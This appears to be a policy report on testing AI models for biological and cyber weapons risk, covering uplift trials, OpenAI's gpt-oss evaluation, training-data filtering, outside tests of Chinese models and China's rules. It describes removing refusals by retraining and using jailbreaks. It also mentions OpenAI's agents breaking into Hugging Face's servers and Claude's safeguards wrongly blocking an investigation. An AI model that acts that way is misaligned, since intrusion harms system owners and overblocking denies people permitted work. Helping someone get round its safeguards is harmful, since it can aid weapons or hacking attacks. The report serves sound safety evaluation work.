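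Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that practical know-how was never much of a barrier. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, published by RAND, they conclude that existing models can already guide motivated users towards a biological weapon. They think safety assessments wrongly assume that such work requires tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people learn by doing and find hard to put into words. In their view, much of what makes an experiment succeed can be written down, and a model can pass it on.

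The laboratory trial gives them some support. More than half of the internet group learned to keep human cells alive to the required standard without a teacher, and Hong and colleagues say this challenges the belief that the skill depends on mentoring. But the AI group's poor results on the central tasks count against the stronger claim that models could already provide good guidance in 2025, at least for novices.

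### Knowledge, planning and hand skill

These results are compatible because they measure different abilities. The Virology Capabilities Test mainly measures written knowledge. Laboratory work also requires planning (choosing materials and methods, and deciding what to do after a failure) and carrying out the plan by hand. A model can have excellent written knowledge while a novice who relies on it still fails at the planning and the hands-on work.

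One result in the computer study suggests that much of AI's benefit came from finding information. In a long virology design task where everyone received the key scientific paper, the advantage of having AI disappeared, with the internet group scoring 58% and the AI group 53%. Zhang and colleagues think this happened because participants with the paper no longer needed to search for it. The result is only weak evidence, because some of the models also refused to help and the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions.

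Poor planning seems to have caused more of the failures than Hong and colleagues first thought. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, who work with SecureBio and RAND, re-examined the AI group's chat transcripts and notebooks for the DNA task. The original analysis had recorded 56 people as requesting the correct materials, but only 12 of them succeeded, so poor lab technique seemed to explain the failures.

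But many of the 56 had asked for several pieces of DNA, only some of them right, and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 people had both the right pieces and a method that could work. Measured against those 29, the success rate at the bench was 41% rather than 21%. They accept that people who chose wrongly might have failed at the bench anyway, so 41% is the most favourable reading.

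Choosing the pieces required no lab work, and a good model should have been able to do it. The models of mid-2025 often got it wrong, and the novices could not tell. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told Hindustan Times that the models would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". A specialist would have caught many of these errors, which may be why AI can speed up trained researchers but still fail to help beginners.

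The novices were not especially good at using the models either. Zhang and colleagues found that the models often scored higher alone than when novices used them. In the laboratory, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work for a model to examine, and those who used AI more were not noticeably better at growing cells. By the end, the AI group was less confident that the models were helping than it had been in the second week. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. Watching someone handle cells probably teaches more about hand skill than reading a description.

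Planning is also where AI help has changed most since the trial. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held the novices back, and handle badly worded questions better. They expect that a new trial could find more uplift. That seems likely, but better advice would not improve a novice's manual skills, and nobody has measured how much difference it would make.

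Current models still have gaps in practical judgement. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave five models the records of 20 real laboratory projects and asked each to choose the next experiment. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the marking criteria. They interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, even though a one-sentence hint showed that they had the knowledge. Unlike a specialist, a novice usually couldn't supply that hint.

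The benchmark is small and comes from a company that works in this field, and each model attempted each task only once. Still, tests like it are closer to laboratory work than knowledge questions are, and they cost far less than a trial. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduces another, with 100 tasks in which models must interpret messy raw data from routine experiments.

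### What this means for a pass line

If China and the United States had both agreed to use this trial as their release test, whether the models of mid-2025 passed would depend on the rule they chose. Under the rule that Gupta and colleagues proposed, a model fails only if a study shows a significant gain, so these models would pass. They would fail if a developer instead had to show that its model does not double a novice's chance of success, because the interval extends to 2.62. If Anthropic's old limit of 2.8 for written plans were applied to laboratory work, they would narrowly pass.

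The verdict therefore depends on the largest effect the two governments would accept, which cannot be determined from biology alone. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* gives one way to think about that limit. Forecasters estimated that the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would double if a future version of the trial found a fivefold uplift. This is opinion, but the forecasters' estimates of the risk moved closer together after they saw the trial's results and each other's forecasts. Officials from rival states could try the same exercise.

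They would then have to pay for a trial big enough to test the limit. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend a 95% chance of detection, which for a doubling from 6.6% takes about 530 people per group, or more than 1,000 in total. In a post for METR (2026), Luca Righetti, another senior author of the original trial, puts its cost at $1.9 million and says it took four people more than a year. He thinks skilled staff are harder to find than money. Measuring how far people get, as well as whether they finish, would give more information per participant, but the two governments would need to agree on how much partial progress counts as dangerous.

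One advantage of a trial like this for states that distrust each other is that it contains almost nothing secret. The tasks are harmless, and Hong and colleagues published their analysis plan and code. A laboratory in Shanghai could repeat the work without seeing anyone's weapons research, which is not true of a nuclear test.

The results might still differ for reasons unrelated to the model. A group with more training, or with access to a different internet, would have a different success rate without AI, and the uplift ratio depends on that rate. Small decisions by the researchers matter too. After the trial ended, but before they knew which participants had used AI, Hong and colleagues cut the amount of virus needed for success to a fifth of the original figure, because they had given participants too little material to reach it. The correction was sensible, but a suspicious government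 might not accept the same change from a rival.

Models go out of date before trials can be completed and published, which is a harder problem than the cost. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running, and the newest one that participants used is now more than 15 months old. Medical research has the same problem. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) found that the median randomised trial tested a model released 21 months earlier. No published study appears to have repeated the laboratory work with 2026 models. Reflection's trial of Beam used current models but was too small to settle the question. Trials of whether AI helps experts, which METR considers essential, would be even harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit and success in original research is difficult to define.

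No company will hold back every model for a year to run a laboratory trial with novices. Righetti proposes running large trials about every six months, each covering several models, and using cheaper tests for the releases in between. The trials would show whether the cheaper tests are reliable. If a trial showed serious uplift, the developer could tighten the safeguards on a model already in use.

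This approach would suit hosted models, as long as the risk in the months before the next trial is tolerable. Righetti says it fails when a release cannot be undone. If a trial finds uplift six months after an open-weight model is released, it is too late to withdraw the model.

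## OpenAI's gpt-oss and tests for models anyone can modify

Users can retrain an open-weight model, so its developer has to find any danger before release, including in versions that users might later create. OpenAI made the first detailed attempt to test for such dangers with gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models it released in August 2025.

Until then, developers had usually reported how often an open-weight model refused unsafe requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) object that these refusal rates describe the published version, which a determined attacker would alter. "Uncensored" versions of many earlier models were already circulating. Wallace and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, therefore modified gpt-oss as an attacker might and tested the result.

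### Testing the altered model

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two questions the company had about the larger model. The first was whether an attacker could retrain it to help novices enough to reach OpenAI's High threshold. The second was whether releasing it would significantly advance what open-weight models can do in biology.

Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who had technical expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars but could not build a comparable model from scratch. Acting as that attacker, they used OpenAI's own training methods to remove the model's refusals and make it as good at biology as they could. The refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general ability. OpenAI did not release the altered version.

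They compared it with o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had judged below High, and with three Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3.

| Test | Altered gpt-oss compared with o3 | Altered gpt-oss compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge (multiple choice) | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
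| Long answers on the stages of an attack | Worse | Within the margin of error of all three |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Worse | Significantly better |
| Four outside tests by SecureBio (average) | About the same | 3–5 points better than DeepSeek R1 |

On the long-answer test, the version that OpenAI released scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered version scored above the estimated 20% for human experts. Even the altered version scored below the experts' 54% on finding errors in protocols.

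OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel, reviewed the results and concluded that the altered model had not reached High. OpenAI also found that another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss on most of the tests. Wallace and colleagues thought the release might slightly increase what people could do with open-weight models in biology but would not significantly advance the frontier. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

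The second finding, which compares the rival models with the released gpt-oss running without web access, is weaker than it sounds. The altered gpt-oss was generally the most capable open-weight model in the study, but Wallace and colleagues lacked the resources to alter the rivals in the same way, so the comparison probably exaggerates its lead. Nobody knows how large the gap would have been if all four models had been altered the same way.

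The first finding relies heavily on OpenAI's own judgement that o3 was below the High threshold. If that judgement was right, a model that performs no better than o3 should be below the threshold too. The threshold also concerns what novices can do with a model, but the study tested models working alone. Wallace and colleagues add that an attacker with better tools or more training data might get more out of gpt-oss than they did.

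OpenAI had little room for error. Less than three weeks before releasing gpt-oss, it had decided as a precaution to treat ChatGPT Agent, a hosted model, as High. It could still release that model behind safeguards, which it could not have relied on for gpt-oss.

### When a similar model is already public

OpenAI's question about advancing the frontier is a form of the marginal-risk argument, that a developer may release a model if comparable ones are already public. The argument is reasonable for a single release. If an attacker can already download an equally capable model, withholding another barely slows him down, while legitimate users lose a cheaper or better tool.

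But test scores do not capture everything that matters to an attacker. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that one model may be easier to run or modify than another, or may make fewer things up. In the 2025 laboratory trial, novices often failed because they could not recognise the models' mistakes. A new model that scored the same as an old one but made fewer plausible-sounding errors could help them more.

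The bigger problem is that the baseline moves when many developers use the argument one after another. Suppose a rule allows each new open-weight model to score up to 4 points more than the best one already public. If the best public score today is B₀, then after n releases that each use the full allowance it will be:

Bₙ = B₀ + 4n

Starting from 40%, five releases take the score to 60%. If models become dangerous at 60%, the fifth release is dangerous, but it passes like the four before it. The allowance is hypothetical, but close to the 3–5 points by which the altered gpt-oss beat DeepSeek R1 on SecureBio's tests.

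Five such releases could happen quickly. If five of the 37 model families that Paskov and colleagues reviewed had each used the full allowance, the best score would have risen by 20 points in 16 months. Developers might not notice the individual increases, because some of OpenAI's tests had margins of error of several points.

Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of open-weight releases could push the frontier to High or beyond even if no single release makes a clear jump. They recommend assessing absolute risk as well as marginal risk. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss by testing it against a fixed threshold.

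A fixed ceiling stops the drift only while every capable developer respects it. Once one company publishes a model above the ceiling, its competitors can argue, with some justification, that withholding their own achieves little. All the open-weight models in OpenAI's comparison came from Chinese companies, so decisions made in China were already affecting what an American company considered safe to publish. OpenAI's release of gpt-oss then gave Chinese developers another model they could cite to justify their own releases.

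The same reasoning can weaken the safeguards on hosted models. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* estimates that closed models are about four months ahead of open-weight ones in ability, and reports that even the most cautious open-weight model refused fewer than half of its dangerous biology prompts. On those figures, a strict filter on a hosted model delays an attacker by a few months. A company whose filter annoys scientists could argue for removing it once a similar model is available to download.

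Wallace and colleagues thought that even small open-weight models might reach High if progress continued at the same pace, so they called for new technical protections and more investment in society's defences against biological threats. They did not say whether OpenAI would stop releasing open-weight models if those protections were not developed.

### Leaving dangerous material out of training

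The refusals in an open-weight model offer little protection against a capable attacker. A study by Guerra's team at RAND found that refusals are cheap to remove from models close to the frontier, and the team thinks many capable actors could obtain such a model and remove them. Researchers have tried to build safeguards that survive tampering, but further training usually defeats these within a few hundred steps (updates to the model's parameters).

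Another approach is to keep the model from ever learning the dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a paper from the research group EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this by training several language models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters, compared with roughly 120 billion for the larger gpt-oss model.

The researchers listed terms connected with biological threats. Their strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two of these terms, about 8% of the main body of training text. In a milder version, a second program checked the flagged documents in the last phase of training and restored the harmless ones. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

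The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version of a test of threat-related biology. O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of ability on tests of general knowledge, reading and common sense, but they caution that removing so much text could have effects that standard tests do not detect.

They then tried to teach the missing knowledge back to the models. The filtered models still resisted after 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant text, more than ten times what the best earlier safeguards had withstood. Retraining on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid the main rival method.

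This is good evidence that filtering works better than adding safeguards later, but the attack took only about 17 hours on two processors, far less computing than the attacker in OpenAI's study could have paid for. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that a few thousand more training steps would cost very little. They expect good training material to be harder to get, since the dataset and test they used had cost more than $200,000 to make, and a truly dangerous dataset would require rarer expertise. Filtering would therefore probably do more to stop a lone novice than an organised group.

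The models in the study were also much weaker than models in use today. They could only answer test questions, and O'Brien and colleagues stopped training them once the unfiltered version got half the questions right on a biology test. The results leave it uncertain how filtering would affect a model that reasons well enough to work out some of the filtered information.

OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss gives some reason to doubt that filtering works. The company filtered hazardous material out of the model's training data and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets. Yet gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability that OpenAI had trained without the same reduction. This does not contradict the result from O'Brien and colleagues, because they tried to remove the subject altogether and OpenAI made only a partial cut. The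 two results do suggest that a developer should test what filtering achieved before claiming credit for it.

The clearest weakness of filtering is that a model can still use information supplied in its prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a scientific abstract containing the answer, the models answered well. Adding another safeguard helped, but no combination of defences worked when the researchers both retrained a model and gave it the text.

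A model that explains what it finds could help novices choose the right materials from the internet, which those in the laboratory trial often could not do on their own. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right text could read it without a model, which is true for an expert. In OpenAI's study, most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and letting the model search the web, and filtering does not block web search.

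Filtering has been less effective in models that work with DNA rather than ordinary language. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) examined Evo 2, whose developers had excluded a large class of viruses from its training data. According to Wei, Siegel and Henderson, who summarised the study on a Princeton University blog, further training quickly and cheaply restored some of the ability that filtering was meant to remove, and some had never gone away. They add that the model's predictions are still too weak and unreliable for anyone to turn them easily into a weapon.

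The difference probably comes from the kind of knowledge involved. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise facts that appear in only a few documents. A model trained on DNA, however, may be able to use the related material that remains to infer what was removed. A standard that accepted filtering as a safeguard would therefore need separate evidence for each type of model.

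Rival governments could check filtering by its results, without seeing each other's training data. They would have to agree on whether the model can look things up during the test and how much retraining it must withstand, since a filtered model could pass after 10,000 steps of retraining and fail after 100,000.

### The case for open weights

Open weights have benefits as well as risks. Wei and colleagues could discover what Evo 2 had retained because they could look inside it, which outsiders cannot do with a hosted model. Open weights also help people defend themselves. After OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, Hugging Face's staff used such models to investigate. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Claude's safeguards had misclassified the investigation as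 an attack and blocked it.

Much of the technology industry publicly supported open-weight models in July 2026, when some American officials were reportedly considering banning US companies from using Chinese ones. Fortune (2026) reported that Nvidia and Microsoft led a coalition urging policymakers to support open weights. CBS News reported that more than 70 companies were behind the coalition's letter, and Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 by 2 August. Google and OpenAI joined within days, although both sell mostly closed models. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) noted that Anthropic did not join.

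In Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the companies argue that open weights let universities, start-ups and public bodies use advanced AI without training a model themselves or depending on one supplier. Customers can keep their data on their own machines and adapt the model to their work. The companies also think that relying on a few closed models is dangerous, because a breach or hidden fault in one could affect everyone who uses it.

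They admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" because the developer loses control and modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that defenders need models as good as the attackers' and that many independent researchers will find more flaws than one company can.

This is a strong argument in cybersecurity, but the letter discusses no other kind of attack, including biological or chemical ones. Dario Amodei, replying for Anthropic three days later, argued that attackers may have a large advantage in biology. He fears that a capable enough model could help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while defending a population against it would take years even in the best case. More copies of the same model would not close that gap.

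The signatories also want protections to address "real and demonstrated harms". For an open-weight model that could help cause mass casualties, this would mean waiting for an attack before acting. The approach makes sense for most products, since regulators can require a repair or recall once harm appears.

Both sides have money at stake, since chip makers and cloud companies earn more when customers run their own models, and Anthropic earns more when customers pay to use Claude. Amodei denies wanting to ban open-weight models, and calls those without dangerous abilities a public good. He wants mandatory tests before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

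The letter also praises rigorous evaluation and red-teaming, so the disagreement is narrower than the publicity suggested. The two sides differ on whether testing should be compulsory and what should happen to a model that fails. Neither Amodei nor the signatories propose a test result that would stop a release. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) compares practice in the European Union, the United States, China and the United Kingdom, and finds no commonly adopted standard for when a developer may publish an advanced model's weights. It recommends using a rigorous risk assessment to decide how open each release should be, with options between full publication and none.

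Amodei says testing would have to be global to work, and thinks China might agree because AI-assisted biological weapons threaten it too. A strategy published by RAND (2026) in August proposes nine measures against AI-assisted biological attacks, including safeguards for open models, screening of people who order biological materials, and faster response to outbreaks. According to the strategy, several of these measures lose their effect if the United States acts alone, which is another reason for countries to cooperate. The screening and outbreak measures would still help if a dangerous model had already spread, when testing before release would be too late.

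## Outside tests of the Chinese models GLM and Kimi

When a company publishes a model's weights, foreign governments can test the model without asking permission. Chinese companies make many of the most capable open-weight models, and American and British testers have examined several of them. Their reports cover hacking in detail and refusals fairly well, but contain very little about whether the models could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon.

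### What American testers learned about GLM-5.2

Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu AI, released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), a government body that tests advanced models, finished its assessment on 8 July and published it on 17 July.

For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the weights and ran the model on its own cloud servers. It checked its setup by reproducing two of Z.ai's reported scores, then ran other tests to see whether the company's broader claims held up.

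Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, CAISI measured 75.3% for GLM-5.2 and 87.1% for Opus 4.8. The gap was wider on PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite programs in another language. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%. This may be because developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident. A shared release test would need private questions too, and each government would have to trust questions it could not publish.

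CAISI compares models using item response theory, a method designed for marking human exams. The method gives each model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ, and estimates both from the test results. The probability that a model completes a task is:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

On the scale CAISI uses in its charts, a model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. A model 400 points better has ten times the odds of success, so it would complete the same task about 91% of the time. CAISI fitted the overall scale to 35 models and 15 benchmarks. GLM-5.2 scored level with GPT-5.2, a hosted model that OpenAI had released six months earlier.

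The formula gives each model a single ability score across all subjects in the data. A model unusually good at virology could get the same score as one unusually good at mathematics. CAISI therefore fits a separate scale for cyber ability, and a release test for weapons risk would need one for biology.

### How often GLM-5.2 refuses

CAISI's biology test of GLM-5.2 covered only the model's safeguards. CAISI asked it a private set of sensitive questions and recorded how often it fully answered and how much relevant detail it gave. GLM-5.2 answered more often and in more detail than the US models tested, but less often than other Chinese models.

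CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct. This matters because novices in the 2025 laboratory trial often failed after following plausible but wrong advice. A model that answers every question badly would look less safe on this test than one that answers half of them well, although the second might be more useful to an attacker.

The testers also left GLM-5.2's refusal training in place. They tried publicly known jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around refusals), but these often made the answers less detailed. Anyone who downloads the model can remove its refusals, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss when testing it. CAISI acknowledges that its results give only a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

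SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI risks, found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. The model refused none of the dual-use biology tasks, which could serve either legitimate research or weapons work.

The two evaluations are compatible if GLM-5.2 mainly refuses requests that are worded in an openly harmful way. CAISI saw this pattern in hacking, where the model refused most plainly malicious requests but none of ten tasks that involved building an exploit (a working attack on a software flaw). Refusal rates therefore depend heavily on how testers phrase their requests, so two governments could honestly test the same model and report very different rates.

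Researchers have also reported weak safeguards in Kimi models, including in how Kimi K2.5 handles weapons requests. The Next Web reports that US models have such weaknesses too.

Refusals also limit what outsiders can measure. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish its cyber benchmark on the model. CAISI avoided this problem by testing versions of the American models with the companies' filters switched off. A laboratory in Beijing would normally have access only to the public version of a hosted American model, with the filters on. The United States can therefore examine China's open-weight models much more thoroughly than China can examine America's hosted ones. An agreement that relied on each side testing the other's models would have to correct for this difference.

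### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, released Kimi K3 as a hosted model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested it together before the planned weight release. They published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July and updated it in August.

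In one test, models had to turn known flaws in the Chrome browser into working exploits. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of the attacker's choice on the target, the most serious outcome, while the most capable models did so in an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

The other main test was a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying, and it completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institutes conclude only that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks once someone gives it access.

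CAISI's own report had given GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4% on the exploit test, not 24%. Small changes in how the testers ran the model may explain the difference. A gap this size would not change any conclusion here, but it could decide whether a borderline model passed.

The timing is encouraging because when a developer offers a hosted version first, outsiders have a short period to test the model before its weights are released and can't be recalled. Z.ai set aside such a period for its next model, GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company said in August it would delay the weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws.

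Two weeks is enough for automated tests, but a laboratory trial like the one in 2025 takes eight weeks, plus time to analyse the results. Moonshot's schedule also restricted the testers, and the way it hosted Kimi K3 let them run only some of their cyber tests. Neither company had to wait for the results or act on them.

### The missing biology results

The Kimi K3 assessment does not cover biology or chemistry. CAISI's evaluation of an earlier model, Kimi K2 Thinking, covered cyber ability, software engineering, scientific knowledge and mathematics. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of tests in several areas of national security, but its published comparison of GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, covers only cyber.

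Neither institute appears to have published a measurement of how well any Chinese model performs tasks related to biological or chemical weapons. CAISI's questions to GLM-5.2 come closest, but they measure its willingness to answer. CAISI's general science tests include some biology, but at the level of student olympiads and graduate exams. SaferAI's finding that GLM-5.2 was a few months behind does concern ability in biology, but comparing it with other models cannot show whether it would make a novice more likely to succeed.

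The institutes may have tested more than they have published. If they found that a downloadable model was good at weapons work, announcing it would tell attackers which model to get, and nobody could recall the copies already downloaded. Publishing hacking results has a clearer benefit because it prompts companies to fix their software.

Secrecy still makes an agreement between rivals harder. A Chinese developer cannot fix a weakness it never hears about, and Beijing has little reason to accept an American claim that a model is dangerous if it cannot see the evidence. The testers could send detailed results privately to the developer and publish only a verdict, which would reveal much less than the tests would.

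### What a lag of four to seven months means

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that leading open-weight models are four to seven months behind the best hosted ones. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

It calculates the lag by finding an older hosted model that performs about as well as the new open-weight one and counting the months between their releases. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 allow the same comparison.

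| Open-weight model | Test | Hosted model with a similar result | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, overall ability | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, cyber ability | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, simulated network attack | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI, short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
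| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI, simulated network attack | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

The last row falls outside AISI's headline range. That range fits the best open-weight model better than open-weight models in general. AISI gives the network simulations less weight because it has fewer of them. It made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

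AISI was unsure whether open-weight models would keep pace after April 2026, when hosted models such as Claude Mythos Preview became much better at hacking. In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits without human help, as Mythos Preview could when Anthropic announced it five months earlier. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer, Z.ai, but their finding is consistent with AISI's range.

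If the United States and Britain required strong safeguards on every model above some level of ability and China did not, the standard would delay an attacker by a few months. Suppose a hosted American model reached that level in January. Its filters would block the attacker, but on AISI's figures he could download a comparable model between May and August and remove its refusals.

The downloadable model might also be cheaper to use. AISI estimates that one run of the simulated network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one run with Claude.

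AISI calls the lag a preparation time. That makes sense for cyber defence, because a company can repair a software flaw in days or weeks, but preparing a population for a new pathogen takes much longer, as Amodei argued. A lag of a few months therefore gives less protection in biology. It is also about as long as the six-month interval Righetti proposes between laboratory trials, so by the time a trial found serious uplift in a hosted model, an open-weight equivalent might already be public.

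AISI warns that its cyber results do not support conclusions about other abilities, so the lag in biology could be longer or shorter than in cyber. SaferAI found a lag of a few months, and SecureBio estimated about four months. Both figures are rough, but they suggest that the lag in biology isn't much longer.

Chinese developers currently lead in open-weight models, so a standard that only China kept would do more to keep a dangerous model from becoming downloadable than one that only the United States kept, at least until a developer elsewhere caught up. American companies make the most capable hosted models, which are likely to reach a dangerous level first. Neither country can therefore manage both risks alone.

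### What Moonshot and Tencent have done

Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, according to The Next Web, and CAISI found that the company had reported no safeguard results of its own. Other Chinese developers have done more.

Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. Hacking knowledge is probably hard to remove, because finding and repairing software flaws requires much of what an attacker needs to know.

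Experiments by O'Brien and colleagues suggest that data filtering may work better in biology. Reports about Kimi K3.1 Pro mention filtering only for cyberattack material, so it is unclear whether Moonshot also filtered biology material.

The Chinese technology company Tencent says its Hy4 model's ability in biology is below the company's own high-risk threshold. This does not show that Tencent removed anything from the model's training. Like Anthropic's judgements on Claude, the claim depends on where the company set the threshold and how hard its testers tried to draw out the model's full ability.

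Outsiders can check Tencent's claim more easily than Anthropic's. Tencent's model card, *Hy4 preview*, explains how users can run the model on their own machines, so a foreign laboratory could remove the refusals and repeat the biology tests. The laboratory would need to know which tests Tencent used and what score the company counts as high risk.

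## China's rules for releasing AI models

China already requires companies to test a chatbot and file it with the government before the public there can use it. The required testing mostly concerns political and social content. Weapons appear in separate guidance that is not legally binding. Chinese law does not set a high-risk threshold in biology, so Tencent used its own when it rated Hy4 below that level.

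### What a company must do before opening a chatbot

The main binding rule is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, and six other government bodies issued the measures in July 2023, and they took effect that August. Any service that can influence public opinion or mobilise people, which includes almost every public chatbot, must undergo a security assessment and file its algorithm with the CAC. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes the result as a licensing regime.

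The Measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt research and internal use. They suit hosted models, where one company runs the service and is responsible for it, better than open-weight models. A developer that published the weights without offering a chatbot could argue that it had no service to file.

TC260, China's national technical committee for cybersecurity standards, set out the details of the test in a technical standard in February 2024. The standard lists 31 risks in five categories and requires the developer to have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, with a minimum number for each risk.

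| Category | Risks | Minimum questions |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of "core socialist values" | 8 | 400 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 450 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | 100 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | 140 |
| Inaccurate or unreliable answers in specialised services | 2 | 40 |

The first category includes subversion, separatism and harm to the country's image, along with terrorism, violence and pornography. The 31 risks do not include help with weapons of mass destruction. Elsewhere the standard advises developers to watch for people using AI to make biological or chemical weapons, but it requires no test questions on the subject. A careful company might put such questions under terrorism or national security.

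To meet the standard, a model must give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample of 1,000 questions. It must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample it ought to answer. The last limit guards against the kind of overblocking that scientists complained about in Claude Fable.

Another government could easily check numbers like these, unlike Anthropic's CB-2 threshold. But they measure how often a model refuses, not what it is able to do, and a 95% refusal rate gives little protection against a persistent attacker. In 14 independent attempts, the attacker would have about a 51% chance of succeeding at least once. That risk may be tolerable for offensive remarks but not for instructions on making a weapon.

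Outside tests also suggest the filing system has not made Chinese models especially cautious about biology. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 and other Chinese models, whose developers operate under these rules, answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models it tested.

Newer binding rules have kept the same emphasis. ASPI's *AI Under Heaven—01*, a newsletter from an Australian research institute, describes a rule on companion chatbots that became enforceable on 15 July 2026. Platforms hosting them must submit a security assessment once they have more than 100,000 monthly users. The rule bans both the emotional manipulation of minors and content that endangers national security. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, conclude that control over politically sensitive content has been the main driver of China's binding AI rules.

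### Weapons in TC260's advisory framework

TC260 deals with weapons more directly in its AI Safety Governance Framework, which it has updated every September since 2024. The framework is not binding, and Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* calls the first version a "toolbox" rather than a new hard law.

That version, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024), warned that AI could greatly reduce the ability non-experts need to design, synthesise, acquire and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. This is close to what Western companies mean by uplift for novices. The framework proposed that developers keep sensitive data about these weapons out of training and get better at tracing how people use their systems, and that the authorities register systems whose computing and reasoning capacities pass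 a certain threshold. It gave no figure for the threshold and did not define sensitive data, so nobody could use the framework to pass or fail a model.

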